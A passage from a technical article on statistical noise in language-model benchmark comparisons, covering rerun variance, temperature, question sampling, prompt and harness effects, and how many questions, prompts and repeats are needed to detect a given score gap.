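One published analysis of benchmark variance seems to suggest that reruns barely matter. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on six benchmarks. It also tested ten reasoning strategies, such as voting over several answers or searching through partial solutions, with a single small model. It repeated most tests 30 times and split the variance of the individual marks into parts for the benchmark, the system, the question, combinations of these three, the repeat and the length of the answer.

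The repeat accounted for only 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies. The paper says that no factor the team could observe explained another 26.7% and 24.8%, respectively.

The repeat part measures only whether a whole run came out better or worse than the others. Luck on single questions mostly cancels out within a run, and it goes into the remainder because the split has no part for the combination of question and repeat. The split already accounts for how well each system does on each question, so the remainder is mainly the difference between a system's repeated answers to the same question, which is the seed variance. It may also include some marking noise, since another model judges the answers on one of the benchmarks.

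About a quarter of the variance in single marks therefore comes mostly from seed noise. The share would probably be higher for one system on one benchmark, because the total variance here also includes differences between systems and between benchmarks.

The small repeat part is roughly what this much seed noise should produce. The six test sets have 50 to 109 questions each, about 85 on average. If the luck on different questions is independent, a seed part of 25% should give a repeat part of about $25\%/85$, or 0.3%. The measured values are two and four times as large, so something may also have shifted whole runs slightly.

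Rerun noise can still change which of two systems scores higher. On one set of 100 questions, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of the comparisons between single runs. If the noise follows a normal curve, the averages of 30 runs would be about four standard errors apart, which is enough to settle which strategy does better on those 100 questions.

### Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem

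Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make a score more repeatable, but this can turn seed variance into question variance. In Miller's example, where the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero raises the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and leaves the total unchanged. On 100 such questions, a single run has a standard error of 5.0 points at either temperature. Unlimited repeats would reduce this to 2.9 points at temperature 1, but at temperature zero every repeat gives the same score, so the standard error stays at 5.0 points.

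In his other example, where the chances run from one third to 1, setting the temperature to zero lowers the standard error of a single run on 100 questions only slightly, from 4.7 to 4.3 points, but shifts the expected score by 8 points.

On CRUXEval, Wang found that question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and seed noise dominated at 0.8, so repeated answers would help much more at 0.8.

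In practice, a low temperature may not even make results repeatable. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares pairs of runs at temperature zero on web development tasks. With one coding model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail, and with another, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did. Two answers to a question with a chance $p$ of success disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the seed variance per task is half the rate of disagreement, or about 0.06 for both models. The standard deviation of the score is then 0.8 points over 980 tasks, but about 5 points for a single project of 20 tasks. One project's score fell from 60% to 25% between runs. Tasks in the same project may pass or fail together, which would make swings of that size more common than this calculation implies.

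Agents are especially sensitive to small differences because each action affects what they see next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. With their own simple harness, lowering DeepSWE-preview's temperature from 1 to 0 left the standard deviation between runs at 1.0 points but reduced the mean score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Potatmitis and colleagues likewise found about as much spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7 in the strategies they tested.

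Temperature also affects whether a comparison is fair, because using the same low temperature for every model could put some at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's accuracy change by up to 15 points as they varied the temperature from 0 to 1. They recommend finding the best setting for each model and then keeping it fixed across tasks.

### Accuracy on these questions or on similar ones

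Whether reruns are enough depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure accuracy on these exact questions (benchmark accuracy) or on similar ones (generalized accuracy). In its February 2026 report, NIST compared ways of estimating both, using results from 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

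The usual standard error formula gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include variation from sampling questions, while for benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed. Running more trials per question narrows the intervals for both measures. NIST also tested a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but it relies on extra assumptions about the data.

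On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so some pairs of models may differ significantly only in benchmark accuracy. For example, suppose models A and B never change their answers between reruns, and on 100 shared questions B alone is right on 12 and A alone is right on 8. B leads by 4 points in benchmark accuracy, and every rerun will show the same lead. But as an estimate of B's lead on similar questions, that figure has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a new set of 100 questions could easily put A ahead.

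STILL-3, another model trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, is a less extreme case. It beat that base model by 6.0 points on the 2024 AIME problems and by 1.7 points on the 2025 problems. Counting only rerun noise, the z-scores for those leads are 2.6 and 0.7. Rerun noise could explain the drop, so it doesn't prove that the first lead depended on the choice of problems. But a reader who had seen only the 2024 result would have been too confident in STILL-3's advantage on competition mathematics.

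Benchmark accuracy is sometimes a good choice. If a company tests agents on the exact 40 workflows it plans to automate, no other tasks matter. Wang gives the example of specific open problems in science, where solving the problem is the goal. Benchmark accuracy also avoids an idealisation that generalized accuracy depends on. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a pool he calls hypothetical and unseen, but benchmark makers usually select and filter questions by hand.

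For most comparisons between models, though, generalized accuracy is the better target. People usually want to know which model is better at mathematics, not to get answers to 30 old competition problems whose solutions are already public, and another 30 problems would have tested that equally well. Assuming the questions are a random draw is more likely to make the error bar too small than too large, since real tasks usually differ from a benchmark by more than a new set of similar questions would. Leaving out question noise would make the error bar even smaller.

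### Error bars that cover only reruns

An error bar based only on reruns can be much too narrow for generalized accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% over ten runs on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so the average has a standard error of $4.8/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.5 points, from reruns alone. At this score, the mark on a single question in a single run has a total variance of 0.205. The spread between runs implies that about 0.07 of this comes from the seed, which leaves about 0.135 from differences between questions. Including the variance between questions raises the standard error from 1.5 to 6.9 points.

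When two models answer the same questions, pairing removes much of the question noise, so an error bar based only on reruns is closer to the correct size at first. It becomes less accurate with every rerun, because the rerun error shrinks towards zero but the question error doesn't. For example, if the gap's standard error from questions is half its standard error from seeds in a single run, a rerun-only error bar is 89% of the correct size after one run of each model, 53% after ten and 34% after 30. Wang usually found a ratio below one half on MATH500. With enough reruns, though, even a very small gap will look significant, whether or not it would hold on other questions.

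Several published evaluations use intervals of this kind. Potatmitis and colleagues calculate theirs by resampling the 30 runs and keeping the questions fixed. Their interval for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 to 0.77, is where the average would probably fall if someone repeated the same six tests. Terminal-Bench is a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, and Wang criticises the paper behind it for including only seed noise in its confidence intervals. Wang also notes that studies of noise between training runs on a fixed benchmark leave out the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

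Other evaluations state this limit. *DeltaSelect* (September 2026), a method for comparing coding agents on a small subset of tasks, estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing one of four recorded outcomes for each task. The paper explains that this measures only run-to-run randomness. *ORAgentBench* (June 2026) reports the standard deviation of three runs and states that it is descriptive, not a confidence interval. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026) uses 52 runs per pairing on one coding task, which shows rerun noise in detail but can't show how much results would vary between tasks.

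Readers also need to check whether a number after "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error. Hochlehnert and colleagues report 28.7 ± 4.8 for the base model, where 4.8 is the standard deviation of single runs, which describes how far one new run might land from the average. That is more than three times the rerun error of the average, but smaller than the 6.9-point error that also includes variation from the questions.

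Resampling the questions is usually safer, even when each model has run only once. Liu and colleagues resample their 32 tasks and estimate that Claude Opus 5.5 is between 0.1 and 18.2 points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Such intervals cover independent run noise as well as task variation, because each task's result already includes the luck of that run, although Liu and colleagues describe them as covering task variation only. The intervals miss only effects that move many tasks together, such as a slower machine during one agent's scoring.

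## How much does the choice of prompt add to the noise?

When the same instruction precedes all 100 questions, its wording can affect the score on every question. Another wording might raise both models' scores, lower both, or help one model more than the other. Resampling the questions or rerunning the models doesn't show this effect, because the wording stays the same each time. The standard errors given so far for the gap between A and B assume one fixed prompt.

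### Prompt effects that cancel in the gap

Suppose A and B have these expected scores under three wordings of the same instructions:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Asks for the answer as a single letter | 52 | 56 | 4 |
| Puts the instructions after the question | 61 | 63 | 2 |

Asking for a single letter lowers each model's score by 8 points, so B's lead doesn't change. Moving the instructions raises A's score by one point and lowers B's by one, which halves the lead. Statisticians call this second case an interaction between model and prompt, because the effect of the prompt depends on the model.

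In symbols, the expected score of model $m$ under prompt variant $v$ is

$$\text{score}_{m,v} = \mu_m + s_v + u_{m,v}$$

where $\mu_m$ is the model's average over all variants, $s_v$ is the shift that variant $v$ causes in both models, and $u_{m,v}$ is whatever the variant does to this model in particular. B's lead under variant $v$ is then

$$\text{lead}_v = (\mu_B - \mu_A) + (u_{B,v} - u_{A,v}).$$

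The shared shift $s_v$ has dropped out. The variance of the last bracket across variants is the prompt variance of the gap, $\tau^2$.

The shift cancels only if both models receive the same prompt. If A's developer used the original wording and B's developer asked for a single letter, the published scores would be 60 and 56, and A would seem better.

Evaluators also can't work out $\tau$ just from how much each model's score varies between prompts. If both scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts and vary independently, $\tau$ is 7.1 points. If they rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.92, $\tau$ is 2 points. Evaluators therefore have to measure the gap between the models under several prompts. The interaction between model and prompt can be large, as it was for originality in Haase and colleagues' creative task.

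### Why more questions don't help

With $N$ questions, $V$ prompt variants and $K$ answers per question and variant, the standard error of the gap becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{S,A}^2 + \sigma_{S,B}^2}{NVK}}.$$

Because $\tau^2$ is divided only by $V$, adding questions or answers does not reduce the noise from the interaction. A wording can also favour A on some questions and B on others, which adds a term divided by $NV$ that the example leaves out.

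In the running example, B's true lead averages 4 points. Let it vary between prompts with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 2 points.

| Design | Standard error of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one prompt, 20 answers, with $\tau$ ignored | 1.1 points | 3.6 |
| The same design with $\tau$ included | 2.3 points | 1.8 |
| 10,000 questions, one prompt, 20 answers | 2.0 points | 2.0 |
| 100 questions, five prompts, 4 answers under each | 1.4 points | 2.8 |

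Once the interaction is included, a very clear result is no longer statistically significant. Using a hundred times as many questions barely helps, and an evaluator who ignored $\tau$ on that larger test would report a z-score of 36. Spreading the same 20 answers over five prompts brings z back up to about 2.8.

Whether $\tau^2$ counts as error depends on the claim, as it does for question variance. A company that will always use one fixed prompt wants to know the gap under that prompt, so z is 3.6. If someone claims that B is better at this kind of task in general, the claim covers wordings nobody has tried, so the lower figures apply.

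To estimate $\tau$, an evaluator tests both models on the same questions under several variants and calculates the gap under each. The variance of those gaps also needs the small-$K$ correction. With four answers per question, seed noise adds 4.9 squared points to the true variance of 4, so without the correction $\tau$ would appear to be about 3 points instead of 2.

Five gaps give only a rough estimate of their standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. An evaluator who estimates the prompt noise from the same five variants should therefore raise the threshold for significance from 1.96 to about 2.6, which a z-score of 2.8 narrowly exceeds.

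### What typos and stray quotation marks do

Changing the prompt had large effects on earlier models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that a single model's accuracy varied by up to 76 points when only details such as capital letters, spaces and separators changed. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studied reworded instructions and called for evaluating models with several prompts instead of one.

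One common response was that larger models would outgrow the problem. *Brittlebench* (March 2026, revised in October), a Meta-led paper, tested that idea on six open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. It altered questions from eight existing benchmarks in four ways. It made word-level changes, such as typos, split or merged words and extra spaces; put spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt; added context, such as personas and emotional phrases; and used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions.

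The table gives the accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
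| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Because the drops were similar, they affect the gaps between models much less than the scores themselves. Padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point and Llama 3.1 8B's by almost 22, so it could change the gap between them by about 21 points. These estimates are rough, because the most harmful change within a type may differ between models.

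Reasoning before answering did little to protect scores from changes to the prompt. With the most damaging word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.38 points when it reasoned first, compared with 2.79 when it didn't.

The rankings of the six open-weight models follow the same pattern. A single change altered their order in 63% of cases, but that figure counts even one swap between two nearly tied models, and with one run per condition some swaps may be seed noise. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, is more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, splitting words or putting spaces around punctuation lowered it to an average of 0.87 to 0.91, about what one or two swaps between neighbours would produce. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt lowered it to between 0.63 and 0.67. If every model had traded places with a neighbour,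 the correlation would only have fallen to 0.83, so these additions must have moved some models more than one place.

*Brittlebench* attributes about half of the variance in individual marks to the prompt for most of the open-weight models, and more than 25% for the commercial ones. Both figures include seed noise, so they are upper bounds on the prompt's share.

Even if the prompt accounts for half the variance of single marks, it may not account for half the noise in the benchmark score. For a score of 60%, the variance of a single mark is 0.24, so half of it is 0.12. A prompt effect that moved the whole score with a standard deviation of 5 points would contribute only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, about 1% of the total. Nearly all of a 50% share must therefore come from individual questions that switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes, some in each direction. On a test with 10,000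 questions, those switches would move the score under any one prompt by about 0.35 points, while the 5-point effect would be no smaller than on a short test.

### Why another estimate is only 2.7%

*Brittlebench* attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to the prompt, but Messing found a much smaller share. Messing's study, published in April 2026 and revised in November, used 200 MMLU questions, three models, four wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats of each combination. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance of the mean score, while the three terms that involve the prompt together explained 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

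Much of the contradiction arises because the two percentages measure different things. *Brittlebench* splits the variance of the score on a single answer, while Messing splits the variance of an average over many answers and four prompts. Suppose a model's variance has a question part of 0.12 and a prompt part of 0.12, and the prompt part comes entirely from individual questions switching between right and wrong when the prompt changes. Averaging over four prompts reduces the prompt part to 0.03, so its share of the total falls from 50% to 20%. Messing also collected 24 answers from each model to each wording of each question, which removes nearly all the seed noise that a single run leaves in the prompt part.

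The choice of prompts probably explains much of the rest. Messing's four variants were all competent instructions in different words. The closest match in *Brittlebench* is paraphrasing, where seven of the eight models lost 1.2 points or less, about as little as Messing found. *Brittlebench* notes, though, that a language model's paraphrase might make a question easier by standardising its language. The large effects came from typos, padding and added context, none of which were in Messing's MMLU prompts.

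The choice of prompt can account for a small share of the noise on 200 questions but a large share on the full benchmark. The averages under the four wordings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. With a single prompt and 200 questions, the wording would contribute about 7% of the variance of the score, because the uncertainty from the questions is much larger. On all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, that uncertainty would be far smaller, and the same 0.7 points would contribute about 84% of the variance. Messing's appendix shows how much such shares depend on the design. For what it calls the operational design, it gives 14.7% for the shared prompt effect and 13.8% for the interaction between prompt and model.

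Neither headline figure measures $\tau^2$. Messing's 2.7% includes the shift that all three models share, which cancels when you subtract one model's score from another's. *Brittlebench* analyses each model separately, so its prompt share includes every switch, even those that happen in two models at once.

### Which prompts pose the same task?

Messing wrote a fifth wording but left it out of the MMLU analysis. It didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the system cut them off. Marking those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. One faulty prompt out of five can therefore make wording look like the largest source of noise instead of a minor one.

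Leaving out the fifth prompt was reasonable, because a response that stops before the answer gives no information about what the model knows. The prompt also broke Messing's rule that variants must keep the same answer format. Under this rule, variants must keep the same task, inserted questions, amount of reasoning and scoring method too, but they may differ in word choice, sentence structure and framing.

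*Brittlebench* allows a change to a prompt if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it, so a question full of typos qualifies. The team had a language model check 100 altered questions for every combination of benchmark and change, and three experts checked samples of the riskiest changes, such as merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

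Both rules are defensible, and the choice depends on what the score is meant to measure. Typos belong in the set if the score is meant to predict how well a model handles prompts from hurried users. If it is meant to measure knowledge of law or chemistry under competent instructions, typos add variance from a different skill. Fixing the rule before seeing any scores helps avoid bias in the estimate of $\tau$. An evaluator who drops prompts because their scores look odd will underestimate $\tau$, and one who adds strange prompts until the model fails can make $\tau$ as large as they like.

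### Close variants on recent models

*Brittlebench* tested models that are about a year old, but newer models still make mistakes when a problem changes slightly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built 136 families of four problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple formatting rule. Each family has an original problem and three edited versions, with renamed objects, reordered clauses or a changed layout. The team gave each problem six times to 18 models, 16 of which came out after the team had finished writing the problems.

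The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the problems correctly on a single try, but their chance of answering all four versions in a family correctly, four times each, averaged only 85.8%. Across all the models, about half of that shortfall came from problems that a model failed in all six attempts, and the rest from problems it sometimes got right. Rerunning one version would reveal the occasional failures but not the consistent ones.

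A model that failed one member of a family rarely failed the others, though it usually would if these failures came from a missing skill. Among the top twelve models, the intraclass correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20. In 61% to 85% of the families where such a model made any mistake, it made all its mistakes on just one of the four members.

Different models often failed the same variant, though. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants had 11 wrong answers in total. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had landed on a random variant. When two models fail the same variant, the effect cancels in a paired comparison, just as the effect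 of a hard question does, so part of the effect of these small edits adds no noise to the gap between their scores.

The benchmark is a limited guide to ordinary prompt noise. It includes a variant only if at least one model on a test panel failed it, so failures are more common than they would be for randomly chosen edits. Some edits also change the correct answer, for example by changing the number of mugs, which makes those variants closer to new questions than to new wordings. Finally, each family has its own edits, so their effects average out over 136 families, whereas a single instruction placed in front of every question can shift the score on a whole test.

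### When the harness acts as the prompt

An agent's harness produces much of its prompt. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the text the model sees, one carries out the model's actions, and one determines when to stop. Messing therefore treats each harness as a prompt variant, so $\tau$ includes how much better a harness suits one model than another.

The effect shows up in official scores on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists for two models under two harnesses:

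| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 74.8% | 0.1 points |
| Terminus-2 | 62.9% | 68.5% | 5.6 points |

Moving from Terminus-KIRA to Terminus-2 lowers the two models' scores by 9 points on average. This average drop cancels when the models are compared, but Claude loses 5.5 points more than Gemini, which changes the gap between them by that amount. The difference makes sense because Terminus-KIRA's developers tuned it for Claude Opus 4.6, but it isn't certain. If each score averages five attempts at every task, rerun noise alone gives the 5.5 points a standard error of about 3.

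Messing estimated the interaction from a much larger dataset of 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses. The estimate uses only combinations with matching settings, so that other differences aren't counted as harness effects. The interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points per model. A gap involves two models, so if their interactions are independent, $\tau$ is $3.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 4.9 points.

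That is a lot of noise for a leaderboard that scores each model under one harness. Even with unlimited tasks and attempts, a gap between two models would have to exceed $1.96 \times 4.9$, or 9.7 points, to be significant as a claim about harnesses in general. Averaging each model's scores over all six harnesses would reduce the 4.9 to 2.0 points. The 3.5 is an average over many models, so $\tau$ may be smaller for closely related models and larger for very different ones.

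The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. The 17 models form 16 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, and the intervals do not overlap for 4 of them. When Messing added the variation between tasks and the harness interaction, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Counting overlapping intervals can hide real differences, however, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If two independent scores each have a margin of $m$ points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches $2m$, but the gap becomes significant at $\sqrt{2}\,m$, or about $1.4m$. The interaction alone gives each score a margin of 6.9 points. With that margin, two models 12 points apart would have overlapping intervals, even though their gap exceeds the 9.7 points needed for significance.

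Messing's second chart avoids this problem by plotting the gap between each model and the next, with intervals for the gap itself. The interval over tasks is paired, and the widest interval adds the harness interaction. A gap passes the test if the widest interval excludes zero. The interaction alone extends that interval by 9.7 points on each side, so only gaps of about 10 points or more could pass. The four published separations may still hold for the narrower claim that one model beats the other on these 89 tasks with this harness.

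Other work also suggests that harnesses matter on this benchmark, but most of it measures their effect on scores rather than on gaps between models. *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness raises a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models under three harnesses on 50 tasks from the related Terminal-Bench Pro. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points. With one attempt at each of 50 tasks and scores near 50%, a difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so a test this small couldn't distinguish an 8-point effect from no effect.

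Some of the harness effect comes from unequal conditions that an evaluator could fix. In *Benchmarks as Software*, which audits the same benchmark, switching from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered a model's score by up to 29.9 points. Raising the time budget for each task closed the gap, because the limit had been stopping the slower harness. By Messing's rule for wordings, two harnesses don't pose the same task if only one of them can meet the time limit. If slower models lose more points under such a limit, the limit creates an interaction. Giving every run enough time removes it without averaging.

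The same audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958. The defects therefore affected the agents' scores much more than their order, as would happen if they had lowered all the scores by similar amounts.

Terminal-Bench's makers have since removed 8 tasks and fixed 19 for version 4.0. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists results for the remaining 66 tasks, and the margin beside each score still reflects only run-to-run variance, according to the page. If the interaction is as large as it was on version 2.0, a lead of less than about 10 points under one harness is weak evidence that the same model would lead under another.

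## How many questions, prompts and repeats does a gap of a given size require?

With one answer to each of 100 questions, the 4-point gap between A and B has a standard error of 4.5 points, which is too much noise to tell which model is better. To avoid discovering this only after the test, an evaluator can first choose the smallest gap worth finding, then use the same calculation to solve for the number of questions, prompts and repeated answers needed to detect it.

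### From the standard error to the number of questions

An observed gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would produce a significant result only half the time, so the test would have 50% power. To reach 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. The minimum detectable gap, meaning the smallest true gap that the test finds with 80% probability, is therefore

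$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\text{SE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE} \approx 2.8\,\text{SE}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, $\beta$ is the chance of missing a true gap of size $\delta$, and the two $z$ values are the corresponding quantiles of the standard normal distribution.

Miller inserts the paired standard error and solves for the number of questions:

$$N = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_{S,A}^2/K_A + \sigma_{S,B}^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

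$\omega^2$ is the question variance of the gap, and the other two variances are the models' seed variances. The models may give different numbers of answers per question, $K_A$ and $K_B$. At 5% significance and 80% power, the squared factor is 7.85. Increasing the power to 90% raises it to 10.5 and requires a third more questions.

For models A and B, $\omega^2$ is 0.0024 and the seed variances are 0.100 and 0.096. With one answer per question, detecting their 4-point gap takes $7.85 \times 0.1984 / 0.04^2$, or about 973 questions. On a test of that length, B would typically be right and A wrong on 117 questions, and the reverse would be true on 78. With only 100 questions, each model must answer each one 11 times to detect the same gap.

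Repeating only one model's answers helps much less than repeating both models' answers. A developer may run its own model ten times but take a rival's marks from a single published run. On the 100 questions, ten answers per question from A and one from B lower the minimum detectable gap from 12.5 points to 9.2. Ten from each lower it to 4.2.

Evaluators rarely know these variances before a test. Wang's rule of thumb is that their sum is near $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the models' average accuracy, when each model answers every question once. A rough guess at $p$ is therefore enough for a first estimate.

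| True gap to detect | Questions at 50% accuracy | At 70% | At 90% | Smallest observed gap that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,622 | 16,483 | 7,064 | 0.7 points |
| 2 points | 4,906 | 4,121 | 1,766 | 1.4 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 1,831 | 785 | 2.1 |
| 5 points | 785 | 659 | 283 | 3.5 |
| 10 points | 196 | 165 | 71 | 7.0 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many questions. A 500-question benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified has a minimum detectable gap of about 6 points at 70% accuracy, so comparing one run of each model will usually fail to detect a 2-point improvement.

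The last column differs from the first because the true gap must be larger than the smallest significant observed gap for a test to detect it reliably. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an observed gap of about 8 points is significant in a paired comparison with one answer per problem. The true gap has to be about 11 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

The formula also assumes independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of one model's score. The test was therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The paper's appendix gives variances adjusted for such grouping, which an evaluator can use directly in the formula.

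### A correction to Miller's example

Miller illustrates the formula with two models whose expected marks range evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives each a variance of 1/12. The correlation between them is 0.5. There is no seed noise, because the evaluator scores each question by the probability of the correct option. The variance of the difference is

$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} - 2 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

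The November 2024 version of the paper gives the paired variance as 1/9, a third less than the unpaired variance of 1/6. Pairing actually halves the variance to 1/12, so a 3-point gap needs about 727 questions, not the printed 969.

The same error affects a second calculation, in which each model answers 198 questions and has a seed variance of 1/6. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable gap from 12.9 points to 6.8, not from 13.2 to 7.5 as printed in the paper.

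These errors are safe because they overestimate how many questions are needed. The assumption of no seed noise matters more. Miller concludes from the example that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. But if each model has a seed variance of 1/6, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 3,630 questions with one sampled answer per question, or about 1,020 with ten. So for models like these, 1,000 questions are enough for a 3-point gap only if the evaluator also removes most of the seed noise.

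### Adding prompts to the formula

When the test uses several prompt variants, B's lead on question $i$ under variant $v$ is the average lead plus a deviation for the question, one for the prompt, one for that combination of the two, and seed noise. Averaging over $N$ questions, $V$ variants and $K$ answers to each combination gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{\omega^2}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{V} + \frac{\kappa^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{S,A}^2 + \sigma_{S,B}^2}{NVK}.$$

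The new symbol, $\kappa^2$, is the question-by-prompt variance of the gap. It measures how much a prompt's wording favours A on some questions and B on others.

| Term | Source of the noise | More questions | More prompts | More answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega^2/N$ | Some questions suit one model better | reduce it | no effect | no effect |
| $\tau^2/V$ | A wording favours one model on the whole test | no effect | reduce it | no effect |
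| $\kappa^2/(NV)$ | A wording favours different models on different questions | reduce it | reduce it | no effect |
| $(\sigma_{S,A}^2 + \sigma_{S,B}^2)/(NVK)$ | Each answer is a random draw | reduce it | reduce it | reduce it |

With a single prompt, $\omega^2$ and $\kappa^2$ have the same divisor, so no data can separate them. An $\omega^2$ estimated from a one-prompt test therefore already includes $\kappa^2$.

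Setting the minimum detectable gap to $\delta$ and solving for the number of questions gives

$$N = \frac{\omega^2 + \kappa^2/V + (\sigma_{S,A}^2 + \sigma_{S,B}^2)/(VK)}{\delta^2/7.85 - \tau^2/V}.$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of questions is enough, so the evaluator needs more than $7.85\,\tau^2/\delta^2$ prompt variants.

In the running example, B's 4-point lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, and $\kappa^2$ is zero. With four answers per question and variant, the numbers are:

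| Prompt variants | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough |
| 2 | about 7,000 |
| 3 | 266 |
| 5 | 99 |
| 10 | 45 |

A third prompt saves more than 6,000 questions here. The change is so abrupt because two variants barely exceed the minimum of 1.96.

Harnesses can require many more variants. Messing's estimate of 3.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 implies that $\tau^2$ for a gap between two models is $2 \times 3.5^2 = 24.5$ squared points. Even with unlimited tasks and attempts, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 8 harnesses ($7.85 \times 24.5/25$), and a 2-point gap would take 49. Few evaluators could assemble 49 good harnesses, so for gaps that small it is more practical to limit the claim to one named harness, in which case $\tau$ doesn't count as error.

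### Few prompts need a higher threshold

These counts assume that the evaluator already knows $\tau$. An evaluator who estimates $\tau$ from the same few variants needs a threshold above 1.96. If the gaps under different variants are normally distributed, that threshold comes from the $t$ distribution with $V-1$ degrees of freedom. The table applies it to the harness example, again with unlimited tasks and attempts.

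| Harnesses | Threshold from the $t$ distribution | Minimum detectable gap, $\tau$ known | Minimum detectable gap, $\tau$ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 8.0 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

With two variants the threshold would be 12.7, which almost no gap could reach. Estimating $\tau$ from the same harnesses raises the number needed from 8 to 10 for a 5-point gap, but only from 49 to 50 or 51 for a 2-point gap.

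An evaluator can avoid much of this work by taking $\tau$ from a larger data set, such as the 17 models and six harnesses that Messing analysed. This assumes that the gap between the two models varies across harnesses about as much as it does for a typical pair. The gap between two versions of the same model may vary much less.

In the running example, five prompts with four answers each would give 80% power on 100 questions if $\tau$ were known. But five prompts require a threshold near 2.6, which lowers the power to about 60%. Spreading the same 20 answers over ten prompts, two answers each, raises it to slightly over 80%.

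### More questions, more answers or more prompts?

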